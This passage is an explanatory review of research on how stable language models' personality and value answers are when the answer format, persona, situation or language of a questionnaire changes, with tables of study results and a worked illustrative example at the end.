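Larger models are still sensitive to format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversed the order of the options, and had the models reply with either the number of an option or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers in the 15 countries surveyed had a standard deviation of 0.114, and changing the format often shifted a model's answers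 by more than that. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of the format for evidence that a model thinks more like people in one country than another.

Khan and colleagues then looked at choices instead of stated opinions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales had an effect of at most 0.09, and rating letters separately instead of side by side had one of at most 0.17. But a format can distort the results for one value and barely affect those for another. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 when the letters differed in long-term or short-term outlook, but only 0.02 when they differed in attitudes to hierarchy.

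Khan and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When the model had to favour one of two countries, it again produced a ranking. When it could also answer "no preference", it did so in every comparison, so all 11 countries got the same score. They conclude that the format largely creates the apparent preference. But they asked about each pair in both orders, which should cancel out a habit of picking the first or second option, so GPT-4o may have a weak preference that appears only when it has to choose. In that case, the forced choice is poor evidence of what the model would do when it can treat people equally.

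### Repeating a question and rewording it

*Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared repeating questions unchanged with rewording them in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and 1,613 two-option dilemmas ten times. The table shows the share of questions on which a model changed its answer at least once. For the dilemmas, the answer is the action the model chose.

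| Model | Questionnaire | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

Du and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire produced more changes because it has six answer options instead of two. Mistral-7B gave the same answers each time the prompts were repeated unchanged, but after minor changes to the prompts, only 21 percent of its answers matched the originals. Choosing among six options at random would give about 17 percent.

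Llama-3-8B tended to pick the second option. When Du and colleagues swapped the contents of the two options in each dilemma, it chose the same action as before only 36 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. When they relabelled the options from numbers to letters, it chose the same action about 87 percent of the time.

The models' own confidence ratings did not reliably predict which answers would stay the same. In another test, a copy of each model argued against its answer for up to nine rounds. The models tended towards extremes, and some did not change their position at all.

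### Short answers and long ones

Questionnaires ask for a single digit, but people often ask chat assistants for several paragraphs of advice. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested whether short and long answers reveal the same priorities in five families of small models. For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and an algorithm designed to rank players in team games estimated which of 301 values the choices favoured. For the long answers, each model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it most preferred, and GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument.

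Priorities from the two formats were only weakly correlated, and post-training raised the correlation modestly. Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring, because Nair and Wang used a different method for each format. Errors in either method would lower the correlation. If each method had a reliability of 0.6, even a model with identical priorities in both formats would show a correlation of 0.6.

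Comparing lists of different lengths avoids this problem because they are all scored the same way. Results from lists of 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than either was to results from lists of 5. Priorities were more consistent in everyday dilemmas than on 63 survey questions about public issues such as crime and automation.

### When earlier answers stay visible

Researchers can clear the conversation after every question or leave the earlier questions and answers in the context. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for personality tests, leaves them in because this is closer to a real conversation. Leaving them in can have a large effect, which differs between small and large models.

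*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive test. In the main experiments, 23 models answered 71 items on the Big Five and on darker traits such as narcissism, in 250 different orders and with 100 paraphrases of each item. Because randomness in the models' output was turned off, any effect of item order comes from having earlier answers in the model's context. Without them, each question would appear in an identical context whatever the order.

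Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those above 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Larger models also gave more extreme scores, which leave less room to vary, so part of the improvement with size may be a ceiling effect. When models could see their earlier answers, the 19 models below 50 billion parameters became much less consistent, while the four larger ones became more consistent.

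Paraphrasing added variation only in the four larger models, possibly because the smaller models already varied so much when the items were shuffled that new wording made little further difference. The result for larger models needs to be checked on more of them. Tosato and colleagues' test could not have given such low p-values with four models if each model had been treated as one data point, so the significance presumably comes from the number of questions.

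Two likely remedies for the variation did not reduce it. Rewriting items to suit a language model, such as replacing "is depressed, blue" with "focuses on negative aspects", left the variation about the same. Having models reason before answering generally increased it. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification in each run, which leads it to a different answer. They conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, but their only evidence is questionnaire answers.

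**How one answer affects the next.** Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of a single earlier answer in 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For example, Armstrong asked a model "Is chess a sport?", wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's answer, and measured how this changed the odds of "Yes" to the next question, "Is chess physically demanding?" The two versions differed in only one token, which must therefore have caused any difference in the odds. The experiment covered 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups.

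Some influence of this kind is reasonable, since a sport is more likely than a hobby to be physically demanding. But most of the effect appears to come from a general signal of having said yes or no, which the models carry forward along with whatever the answer implies about chess. Armstrong found that in each model, saying "Yes" instead of "No" shifted the internal activity in a similar direction across topics. Removing that one shared direction left at most 17 percent of the effect.

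The signal sometimes pushes the next answer away from the last one instead of toward it. Adding the same amount of signal had this opposite effect for 0 to 21 percent of questions in three base models, and for 14 to 49 percent in their post-trained versions. In one small Qwen model the figure was 96 percent, and changing only the system prompt reversed the signal's effect in that model. Leaving earlier answers visible can therefore make a model look more or less consistent than asking each question separately would.

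### Why the verdicts differ

Model size explains part of the disagreement. Shu and colleagues tested mostly small models, while Moore and colleagues based their favourable conclusion on models with at least 34 billion parameters. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models vary less. But the models that Khan and colleagues tested were among the largest available, so size can't explain all of the disagreement.

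Measured consistency also depends on the choice of questions. Models answer more consistently on uncontroversial topics and everyday dilemmas than on disputed public issues. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, likewise finds models generally more reliable on personality tests than on political opinions. A study with questions mainly about euthanasia and abortion will therefore find more inconsistency than one with questions about whether the model is hard-working.

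The same answers can also count as consistent by one measure and unstable by another. Suppose that, under every wording, a model has a 90 percent chance of answering "4" and a 10 percent chance of answering "5". By the measure that Moore and colleagues use, it is perfectly consistent, because the probabilities never change. But its answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, about the level that Tosato and colleagues call substantial instability. If it answers each question ten times, it will change its answer at least once on about 65 percent of the questions, which is worse than Qwen2.5-7B did on the values questionnaire.

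The same review reports that models often have high *internal consistency*, a kind of reliability in which answers to different items on one trait fit together within a single version of a test. Agreement between equivalent versions, another kind of reliability, is often low. ChatGPT's scores under the three templates show why internal consistency is not enough, since a coherent set of answers may still depend on the template.

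### What steady answers can hide

A model may give the same answer every time because it has memorised which answers usually go with a questionnaire's familiar wording. Paraphrasing the questions is a partial check. It made the four largest models' answers vary more, as we would expect if they had memorised answers, though Tosato and colleagues didn't test that explanation. New questions that measure the same trait would be a stronger check, because a paraphrase may be close enough to the original to trigger the memorised answer.

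A model may also copy its earlier answers. If it has agreed with the last ten statements, it may agree with the next one to continue the pattern. Large models' greater consistency when they can see their earlier answers could therefore come from a stable trait or from copying. Experimenters can separate the two by also asking each question in a fresh conversation, or by planting false earlier answers, as Armstrong did. If the planted answers change the model's later ones, its consistency depends at least partly on what it appears to have said before.

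## Experiments that assign a persona or describe a situation

Telling a model that it is shy, or that it has just lost its job, perhaps should change its answers, whereas rewording a question should not. Experiments that assign a persona or situation measure how much it changes the model's scores, and whether the model keeps the persona when the conversation or setting changes. Many models adopt a persona more successfully than they maintain it.

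### Setting a trait by prompt

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested how precisely a prompt can set a Big Five trait. They took adjectives that mark the low and high ends of each trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and extended the list to 104. Qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" gave nine levels per trait. They combined each level of each trait with 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes") and had the model answer a 300-item questionnaire for every combination. They presented each item separately, so earlier answers could not affect later ones.

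In 11 of the 12 models, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score was at least 0.80. Rank correlation measures only whether the scores rose in the right order, so the researchers also compared the median scores at the lowest and highest levels. The gap between these medians, which can be at most 4 on the five-point scale, was 3.67 for Google's Flan-PaLM 540B but only 0.78 for the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct.

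Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. Trait scores for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still moved by at least 2.5 points on average. But the agreeableness score of Flan-PaLM 8B rose only from 2.88 at "extremely low" to 3.52 at "extremely high", compared with 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt mentioned no other trait.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) applied the same prompts to a different set of models. Yu and colleagues used a simpler method, telling GPT-4o-mini to be low, medium or high on each of the five traits. Its extraversion averaged 21, 35 and 53 on a scale from 12 to 60. Neuroticism ranged from 14 to 55, but openness only ranged from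 29 to 50, so the model was much better at simulating low neuroticism than low openness.

These results are partly circular. A prompt that describes a character as extremely talkative almost states the answer to the questionnaire item "I am the life of the party". Serapio-García and colleagues therefore also had four large models write social media posts from the same prompts and used text-analysis software to rate the personality in the posts. The ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

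The higher figure does not mean that questionnaires work better on models, because the prompts ran from one extreme of each trait to the other, whereas most people are somewhere in the middle, and a wider range of scores raises a correlation. The same prompt also produced both the answers and the posts. The experiment shows that a persona affects both a model's questionnaire answers and what it writes, but it does not test whether a questionnaire can predict the behaviour of a model with no persona.

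### Whether a persona's values fit together

A convincing persona also needs values that make sense together. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, where neighbours tend to go together and opposites conflict. For example, people who care a lot about dominating others rarely rate benevolence highly. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tested whether models reproduce this pattern. They had six models answer all the items of a newer version of the PVQ in a single session. This version has 57 items and divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

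The researchers compared five prompts. One gave only the questionnaire's instructions. Each of the others added a name, a demographic description (age, gender, occupation and hobby), a short character sketch that the model had written, or a "value anchor". The anchor was an instruction to answer as a person with one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

After 300 sessions with each prompt, Rozen and colleagues calculated how the 19 values correlated across sessions and drew a map with correlated values close together. They then measured how far this map was from one based on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Zero would be a perfect match. These are the results for four of the models with the randomness turned off:

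| Model | Instructions only | Name | Demographic description | Character sketch | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The value anchor gave the best match in nearly every case. With the randomness on, character sketches did equally well for GPT-4, and demographic descriptions did slightly better for Gemma 2 27B (0.15 against 0.17).

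Anchors work because they also change the answers about other values. A model told to care about one value also gave high scores to the values next to it on the circle and low scores to those opposite, although the prompt mentioned none of them. The models have evidently learned which values people tend to hold together.

However, the good match comes partly from the design. The anchors covered all 19 values, so the 300 sessions simulated a population spread around the whole circle. With instructions only, the sessions sometimes barely differed, and the correlations then reflected mostly noise. One person who took the questionnaire 300 times would not reproduce the circle either, so the poor match in the first column is weak evidence that a model's default character has incoherent values. With instructions only, models also sometimes gave conflicting answers to questions about the same value,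 which is better evidence of incoherence.

### Whether a persona survives small talk

Coherent answers within one session do not guarantee the same answers in the next. Kovač and colleagues tested this with 21 models, using the following procedure:

1. The experimenters assign a persona, for example "You are Gandalf from J. R. R. Tolkien's Middle-earth legendarium." They used 60 Tolkien characters and 50 real people, including Marilyn Monroe and Joseph Stalin.
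2. A second copy of the model plays a human user. The experimenters write its first message, which sets one of five topics: grammar, a joke, a poem, the Battle of Hastings or chess.
3. The two copies exchange three messages.
4. The experimenters ask one item from the 40-item PVQ. They return to the same point in the chat for every item, so that no answer can affect another.
5. They rank the characters on each value and correlate the rankings between every pair of topics.

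The model answers the questionnaire only after the chat, so the results show how much the chat's topic affects the answers, but not how much the answers differ from those the model would give without a chat.

The order of the characters was more stable in the Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families than in the Llama 2 and Phi families. But even the best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of only 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. Qwen-72B scored 0.24 and 0.46. The two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 0.20 and 0.15 for the Tolkien characters.

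Kovač and colleagues compare these figures with two long-term studies of people, in which the rank-order stability of values was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. The comparison favours the models, since the people had years to change and the models had only a few lines about chess or grammar. Gandalf and Sauron should also be easier to tell apart than two ordinary 20-year-olds. The models still scored lower, so they clearly failed to keep the characters distinct.

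Models with no persona did better on profile stability, scoring 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and 0.73 for Qwen-72B. Mixtral's score was only somewhat lower when it played characters.

Post-training raised profile stability but had a mixed effect on rank-order stability. Kovač and colleagues suggest that training a model to be a well-behaved assistant makes it worse at playing villains. The newer version of GPT-3.5 was slightly less stable than the older one throughout, which fits this explanation, but OpenAI hasn't said what changed between them. Three Mistral models of the same size differed widely, so size alone explains little of the variation.

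Five topics are a small sample of possible conversations. When Kovač and colleagues used 14, Mixtral's average stability fell to 0.33. Stability also tended to be lower after longer opening messages. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) extends the approach by placing each item in 625 backgrounds, which combine four aspects of the context at five levels each. Unlike a list of topics, this grid can show which aspect changes the answers.

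### Describing a place or a life event

Losing a job might change how someone describes themselves. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of six life events, such as marriage and unemployment, and six places, such as a bar and a workplace. They collected 39,240 records from four models and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, both running on GPT-4o-mini. The frameworks are designed for tasks with many steps, but here they only answered questionnaires, so the results don't show how an agent would act in these situations.

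Each system took a Big Five test, then took it again with a situation in the prompt. The second prompt also included the instruction "Immerse yourself fully in this situation," a suggestion that the place and event might influence the model's answers, and the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers. A person given these instructions would probably guess that the experimenter expected a change. But the old scores might have encouraged the model to repeat itself. To separate these influences, the experiment would have needed a condition with the same instructions and old scores but no new situation.

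Yu and colleagues report these ICCs for repeated tests:

| System | Baseline, single test | Baseline, average | With situation, single test | With situation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| CAMEL | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

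The single-test figures fell for every system, so describing a situation made the answers somewhat less repeatable. The averaged figures are harder to compare because Yu and colleagues describe five trials for the baseline but three runs per assessment elsewhere. By the Spearman-Brown formula, GPT-4o-mini's single-test ICC of 0.64 should rise to about 0.84 when three tests are averaged and 0.90 when five are. Averaging fewer runs could therefore explain nearly all of the drop in its averaged ICC from 0.91 to 0.85.

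An ICC for repeated tests also doesn't show how far the situation moved the scores. With a situation in the prompt, AutoGen had the highest single-test ICC of the five systems, yet its conscientiousness score dropped by nearly 20 points in several places. GPT-4o-mini on its own typically lost about 2 points. AutoGen ran on the same model, so the difference must come from what the framework adds, such as its own instructions.

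Descriptions of life events also had large effects. Describing a divorce lowered GPT-4o-mini's extraversion by 10.3 points and raised its neuroticism by 11.6, nearly a quarter of the scale. Describing a marriage or a new relationship raised Gemini's extraversion by up to 9.3 points.

**Comparison with people.** Yu and colleagues conclude that models change in the same direction as people but often by at least ten times as much. Their figures don't support a claim that precise. One table gives an average change after divorce of 6.27 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude, but Yu and colleagues describe Claude as reacting more strongly, so the two numbers can't be on the same scale. The corresponding table for places shows people changing more than any of the models. The appendix also lists the tested models as GPT-4o and Claude 2.0, instead of those in the main text.

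The models probably still exaggerate somewhat, because the human studies found average changes after life events of only about a tenth of a standard deviation or less. But those studies measured lasting changes in personality, while the prompt asked the models to answer as though the event were happening now. Someone in the middle of a divorce might also report far more anxiety than they would a few years later.

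**Personas in different situations.** GPT-4o-mini also answered with personas that were low, medium or high in a trait. Across the different places, highly conscientious personas scored about 1.6 points lower on conscientiousness, while personas low in it scored about 1 point higher. Yu and colleagues interpret this as the persona limiting how the model can change. A simpler explanation is that scores near either end of a scale have more room to move toward the middle than away from it, so random noise alone could produce some of this pattern.

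### Combining personality with a role and a style

Prompts often assign a role and a speaking style as well as a personality. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, varied all three in conversations between two copies of GPT-5.2. They specified a high level of one Big Five trait or no trait, made the model a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, and asked for an emotional style, a rational style or no particular style. They ran each combination 20 times in English and 20 times in Japanese, for 1,080 conversations in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the personality that the model's words conveyed.

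The table shows how much of the variation in the English ratings each instruction explained. The rest comes from combinations of instructions and from differences between conversations with the same prompt.

| Rated trait | Personality | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
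| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

A model told to be neurotic sounded neurotic almost regardless of its assigned job or style, but how conscientious it sounded depended much more on style than on its assigned personality. The share of the variation each instruction explained also depends on how strongly it was worded. The style prompts asked for expressions "as emotional as possible" or as rational as possible, while the personality prompts only listed adjectives. A milder style prompt would probably have explained less.

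The salesperson role made most of the personas sound alike, and only the neurotic one clearly stood out. The same instruction could also have different effects in different roles. For example, an instruction to use an emotional style made a conscientious persona sound less conscientious in a casual chat, but not in a shop.

Nagao and colleagues had a second model, o3-mini, rate the English conversations. Its ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness, so the results for agreeableness are less certain. No humans rated the conversations, and both jobs involved the same electronics shop.

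In Han and colleagues' experiment, as in the electronics shop, the persona was harder to recognise in some types of conversation than in others. A language model's ratings of the agents differed more clearly between high and low personas in casual introductions and in the joint decision about artworks than in the refund dispute or when the agents comforted someone.

### Human-like flexibility or following the prompt

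Han and colleagues compare these changes to the way people adapt to situations, as do Nagao and colleagues. It is normal, for example, for an outgoing person to be quieter at a funeral than at a party. The models' changes are often similarly sensible. GPT-5.2 sounded more conscientious when buying or selling a microwave than when chatting, and Gemini described itself as more sociable after a scenario in which it fell in love. Han and colleagues add that researchers still need to establish whether such changes serve a purpose for models as they do for people.

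Alternatively, the model may be doing what the prompt asks. Its training data includes many accounts of divorce, so when a prompt tells it to imagine one, it writes the answers that a divorced character would give. Both explanations can fit the same answers. But if a model adapts as people do, a relevant situation should affect its answers even when the prompt doesn't tell it to take the situation into account, whereas if it is only following instructions, the effect should mostly disappear without them.

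Yu and colleagues' results don't distinguish between the two explanations, because every situation came with an instruction to become immersed in it. The simpler one is that the models were following the prompt. This also accounts for much of what Nagao and colleagues found, since speaking as rationally as possible is close to how a conscientious person talks.

In Han and colleagues' study, agents used about the same share of positive-emotion words in a friendly introduction as in an angry refund dispute. The share was about 10.3 percent for highly agreeable agents and about 4.6 percent for disagreeable ones. People would presumably use fewer positive words in the dispute, so this is some evidence against the idea that the agents have human-like flexibility. However, a language model rated the tone of the disputes as more negative, so the agents may have adapted in ways that word counts don't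 capture.

Neither explanation applies to the results of Kovač and colleagues. They did not instruct the models to change their values when the topic was a game of chess, yet the characters' order changed considerably from one topic to another. This is instability in the ordinary sense, at least in the models they tested, which date from 2023 and early 2024.

A better test would mention the life event in passing during a conversation, without telling the model to consider it, and compare its effect with that of an irrelevant event described at the same length. Experimenters could also tell some of the models that their personality has stayed the same. If neuroticism still rose after the divorce but not after the irrelevant event, and the personas kept their rank order, that would be good evidence of human-like flexibility.

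## Experiments that change the language

Translating a question replaces every word the model reads, so it is a harder test of consistency than a paraphrase. It also makes a change in the score harder to interpret. Suppose a model scores higher on tradition in Arabic than in English. The translator may have chosen a word with a slightly different meaning. The model may have inferred that the user is an Arabic speaker and given the answers it predicts Arabic speakers would give. Or the model may be worse at Arabic and have misinterpreted some items. Comparing scores in the two languages is not enough to determine which of these happened.

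### What a translation can change

Psychologists have the same problem when they compare countries. A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of a trait give the same answers whichever version they take. Without it, a gap between two countries may come from the questions rather than the people. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews a dispute over how strict this requirement should be. Some researchers, including Christian Welzel, who created an index of "emancipative" values such as autonomy and equality, consider strict invariance too demanding. Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Sokolov found that only one part of Welzel's index, on personal choice, was equivalent across countries.

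With models, experimenters at least know that the same respondent took both versions. They can also compare models to check whether an item's meaning changed in translation. If it did, most models' answers should shift in the same direction, whereas a shift in only one or two models suggests a cause specific to those models. This check isn't conclusive, because models with similar training data may also share assumptions about Arabic speakers that shift their answers in the same way.

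In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave six models 21 psychological questionnaires in eight languages. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5 to 20.2 percent of the maximum score. The largest difference was in Arabic, where the models rated God's love as much more important to their self-worth. In Japanese and Chinese they scored about 9 percent higher on the emotional side of perfectionism, and in Russian 8.2 percent higher on extraversion.

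The Arabic result suggests that the models were answering as an imagined Arabic speaker. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling them to play someone taking a psychological test, since a person who takes a test in Arabic probably speaks Arabic. Xie and colleagues used the role-play because models often decline to describe their feelings, and it raised the share of valid answers from 70 to 90 percent. But translation could also explain any single difference, since software translated the items and two researchers checked only a sample. The role-play prompt alone changed scores by 4 percent or more on 26 subscales, so a 5 percent difference between languages is not much larger than the effect of a new instruction.

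### Separating the question from the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most comparisons change the language of the question and the reasoning together. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the two independently. A model read a story in English or Chinese, reasoned in English or Chinese as the prompt instructed, and judged whether the narrator had behaved wrongly. The stories were 847 personal conflicts from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Nine models completed all four combinations.

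For each model, the effect of the reasoning language is the average change in the share of narrators it condemned when only that language changed:

effect = ½ × ( |S(E, C) − S(E, E)| + |S(C, C) − S(C, E)| )

Here S(E, C) is the share condemned with an English story and Chinese reasoning. The effect of the story language is calculated the same way, with the reasoning language held fixed. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved the share by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the story language moved it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. Models were generally more lenient in Chinese.

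Translation can't explain the effect of the reasoning language, because the story's text stays the same when only the reasoning language changes. Li and colleagues translated the stories with language models and found a similar ratio between the two effects when they used Google Translate instead.

The story language matters more if we count how many individual verdicts change. On the Reddit stories, changing it flipped about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, and on the Chinese dilemmas it flipped more in seven of the nine models. The share condemned still barely changes, probably because these flips go both ways and partly cancel. If 20 of 100 verdicts flip, 12 towards leniency and 8 towards severity, the share condemned falls by only 4 points. If 14 of the 20 flips are towards leniency, it falls by 8. A change of meaning in translation could still be a cause of the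 flips that come from changing the story language.

Part of the reasoning language's effect may come from something other than language. One of the prompts told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which also assigns a persona. When Li and colleagues asked for answers in Chinese that applied English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Some models ignored the instruction to reason in English about Chinese stories. Among those that mostly complied, the reasoning language had 1.6 times the effect of the story language on the Chinese dilemmas, compared with 2.1 times for all models.

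The averages also hide large differences between models. Changing the reasoning language moved Ernie 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, by more than 20 points, but moved Claude Sonnet 4 by less than 3.

### Comparing models with native speakers

If a model adopts the values of a language's speakers, its judgements in that language should match theirs. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13 open models in six languages. Three of its four sets of dilemmas were translated. The fourth, UniMoral, has native text in every language and labels from native speakers, so any advantage for English on it can't come from translation.

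The models' F1 score, which is 1 when every judgement matches the majority of the human judges, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5 and always giving the same answer would score 0.33. The Hindi result therefore looks more like a response bias or a failure to understand than a different morality. Speakers of some languages may also disagree with each other more, which would lower any model's score.

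Farid and colleagues also used another language model to label the arguments in the reasoning of their best model, Qwen3.5-27B. Arguments from consequences were the most common in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty were. So the models' principles seem to vary less between languages than their agreement with native speakers does.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested twelve Chinese social values, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. They wrote 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese, each with one option that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it, and had human reviewers check translations into five other languages. Four open models then rated how well the option upholding the value matched their own choice. These are the average scores in four of the languages, where a higher score means stronger support:

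| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

None of the four models showed the strongest support in Chinese, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese text makes a model adopt Chinese values. Mistral 7B had by far its lowest score in Chinese, most likely because its developers trained it mainly on English and its Chinese is weak. The answer format also matters. When Qwen3-8B chose between the two options instead of rating one, its average probability of upholding the value was between 61.7 and 62.7 percent in all four languages.

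### Language and stated nationality

Researchers can also test whether a language works as a hint about nationality by stating the nationality outright and comparing the effect with that of changing the language. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models, half Chinese and half American, two sets of questions in English and in Chinese. The prompt either assigned the model Chinese or American nationality or did not mention nationality. One set was a 36-item questionnaire on moral concerns such as care and loyalty, and the other was 19 items from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable.

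All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues measured similarity with what amounts to a correlation between a model's ratings and a person's. On the World Values Survey items, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, even when the comparison with Chinese people used the models' answers in Chinese. Using a group's language raised a model's similarity to that group by only 0.042, and assigning the model that group's nationality raised it by 0.038. The effects on the moral questionnaire were smaller, at 0.017 and 0.014, but that questionnaire is a weaker test because the average Chinese answers on it were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

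Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found a clearer difference between language and nationality. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic for Jordan and Spanish for Mexico. They then measured how far each answer moved from the model's answer in English, and whether it moved closer to the answers of people interviewed in that language or country. Both distances run from 0 to 1, and the ranges cover the four models' averages:

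| Prompt, in the local language | Distance moved | Movement towards people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.11 to 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.01 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.15 to 0.17 | −0.01 to 0.04 |
| Answer as if from the country | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Predict how someone from the country would answer | 0.21 to 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

Changing only the language moved the answers about half as far as asking for a prediction did, but on average it brought them no closer to the speakers' answers. Some of that movement may be sampling noise, since the study has only one answer for each combination. The English answers started at a distance of 0.31 to 0.37 from people's, and even the best prompts closed only a small part of that gap. Predictions improved most on religion and were poor on trust in institutions.

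*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points out that a country's name may evoke its people's measured attitudes or merely what others say about them. Both can produce the same answers, so answers that move in the right direction don't prove that a model knows what people in that country think.

The language of a persona's description can also differ from the language of the questions. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) tested this with JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. JEV answered 24 survey items as matched Saudi and American personas. The difference between the Saudi and American personas' answers, measured along the same direction as the published difference between the countries, was 87 percent as large as that difference in English and 62 percent as large in Arabic.

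Asseri and Asseri then paired English instructions and personas with Arabic items, and the reverse. The difference was smaller mainly when the items were in Arabic, so the Arabic persona description was not the main cause. The remaining possible causes are the translation of the items and JEV's weaker Arabic. Its developer trained it mainly on English, and it was less confident in Arabic. With no persona, its answers in both languages were closer to those of its American personas than to those of its Saudi ones. Other models may behave differently, especially those that reason in text.

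### How a stable profile can hide changed judgements

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that the value profiles of ten models correlated at 0.95 or more between the English PVQ and a validated Chinese translation. Individual judgements could still change a lot between the two languages. Suppose a model has the invented scores below and resolves each dilemma in favour of the higher-scoring value.

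| Values in conflict | English scores | Chinese scores |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism or benevolence | 5.5 and 5.4 | 5.4 and 5.5 |
| Self-direction or security | 5.1 and 5.0 | 5.0 and 5.1 |
| Conformity or achievement | 4.3 and 4.2 | 4.2 and 4.3 |
| Stimulation or hedonism | 3.7 and 3.6 | 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Tradition or power | 3.0 and 2.9 | 2.9 and 3.0 |

The two profiles correlate at 0.99, yet the model makes the opposite choice in all five dilemmas. Ten values form 45 pairs, and its choices for the other 40 stay the same. The number of flips therefore depends on how many dilemmas are close calls, and researchers studying moral conflict tend to pick those.

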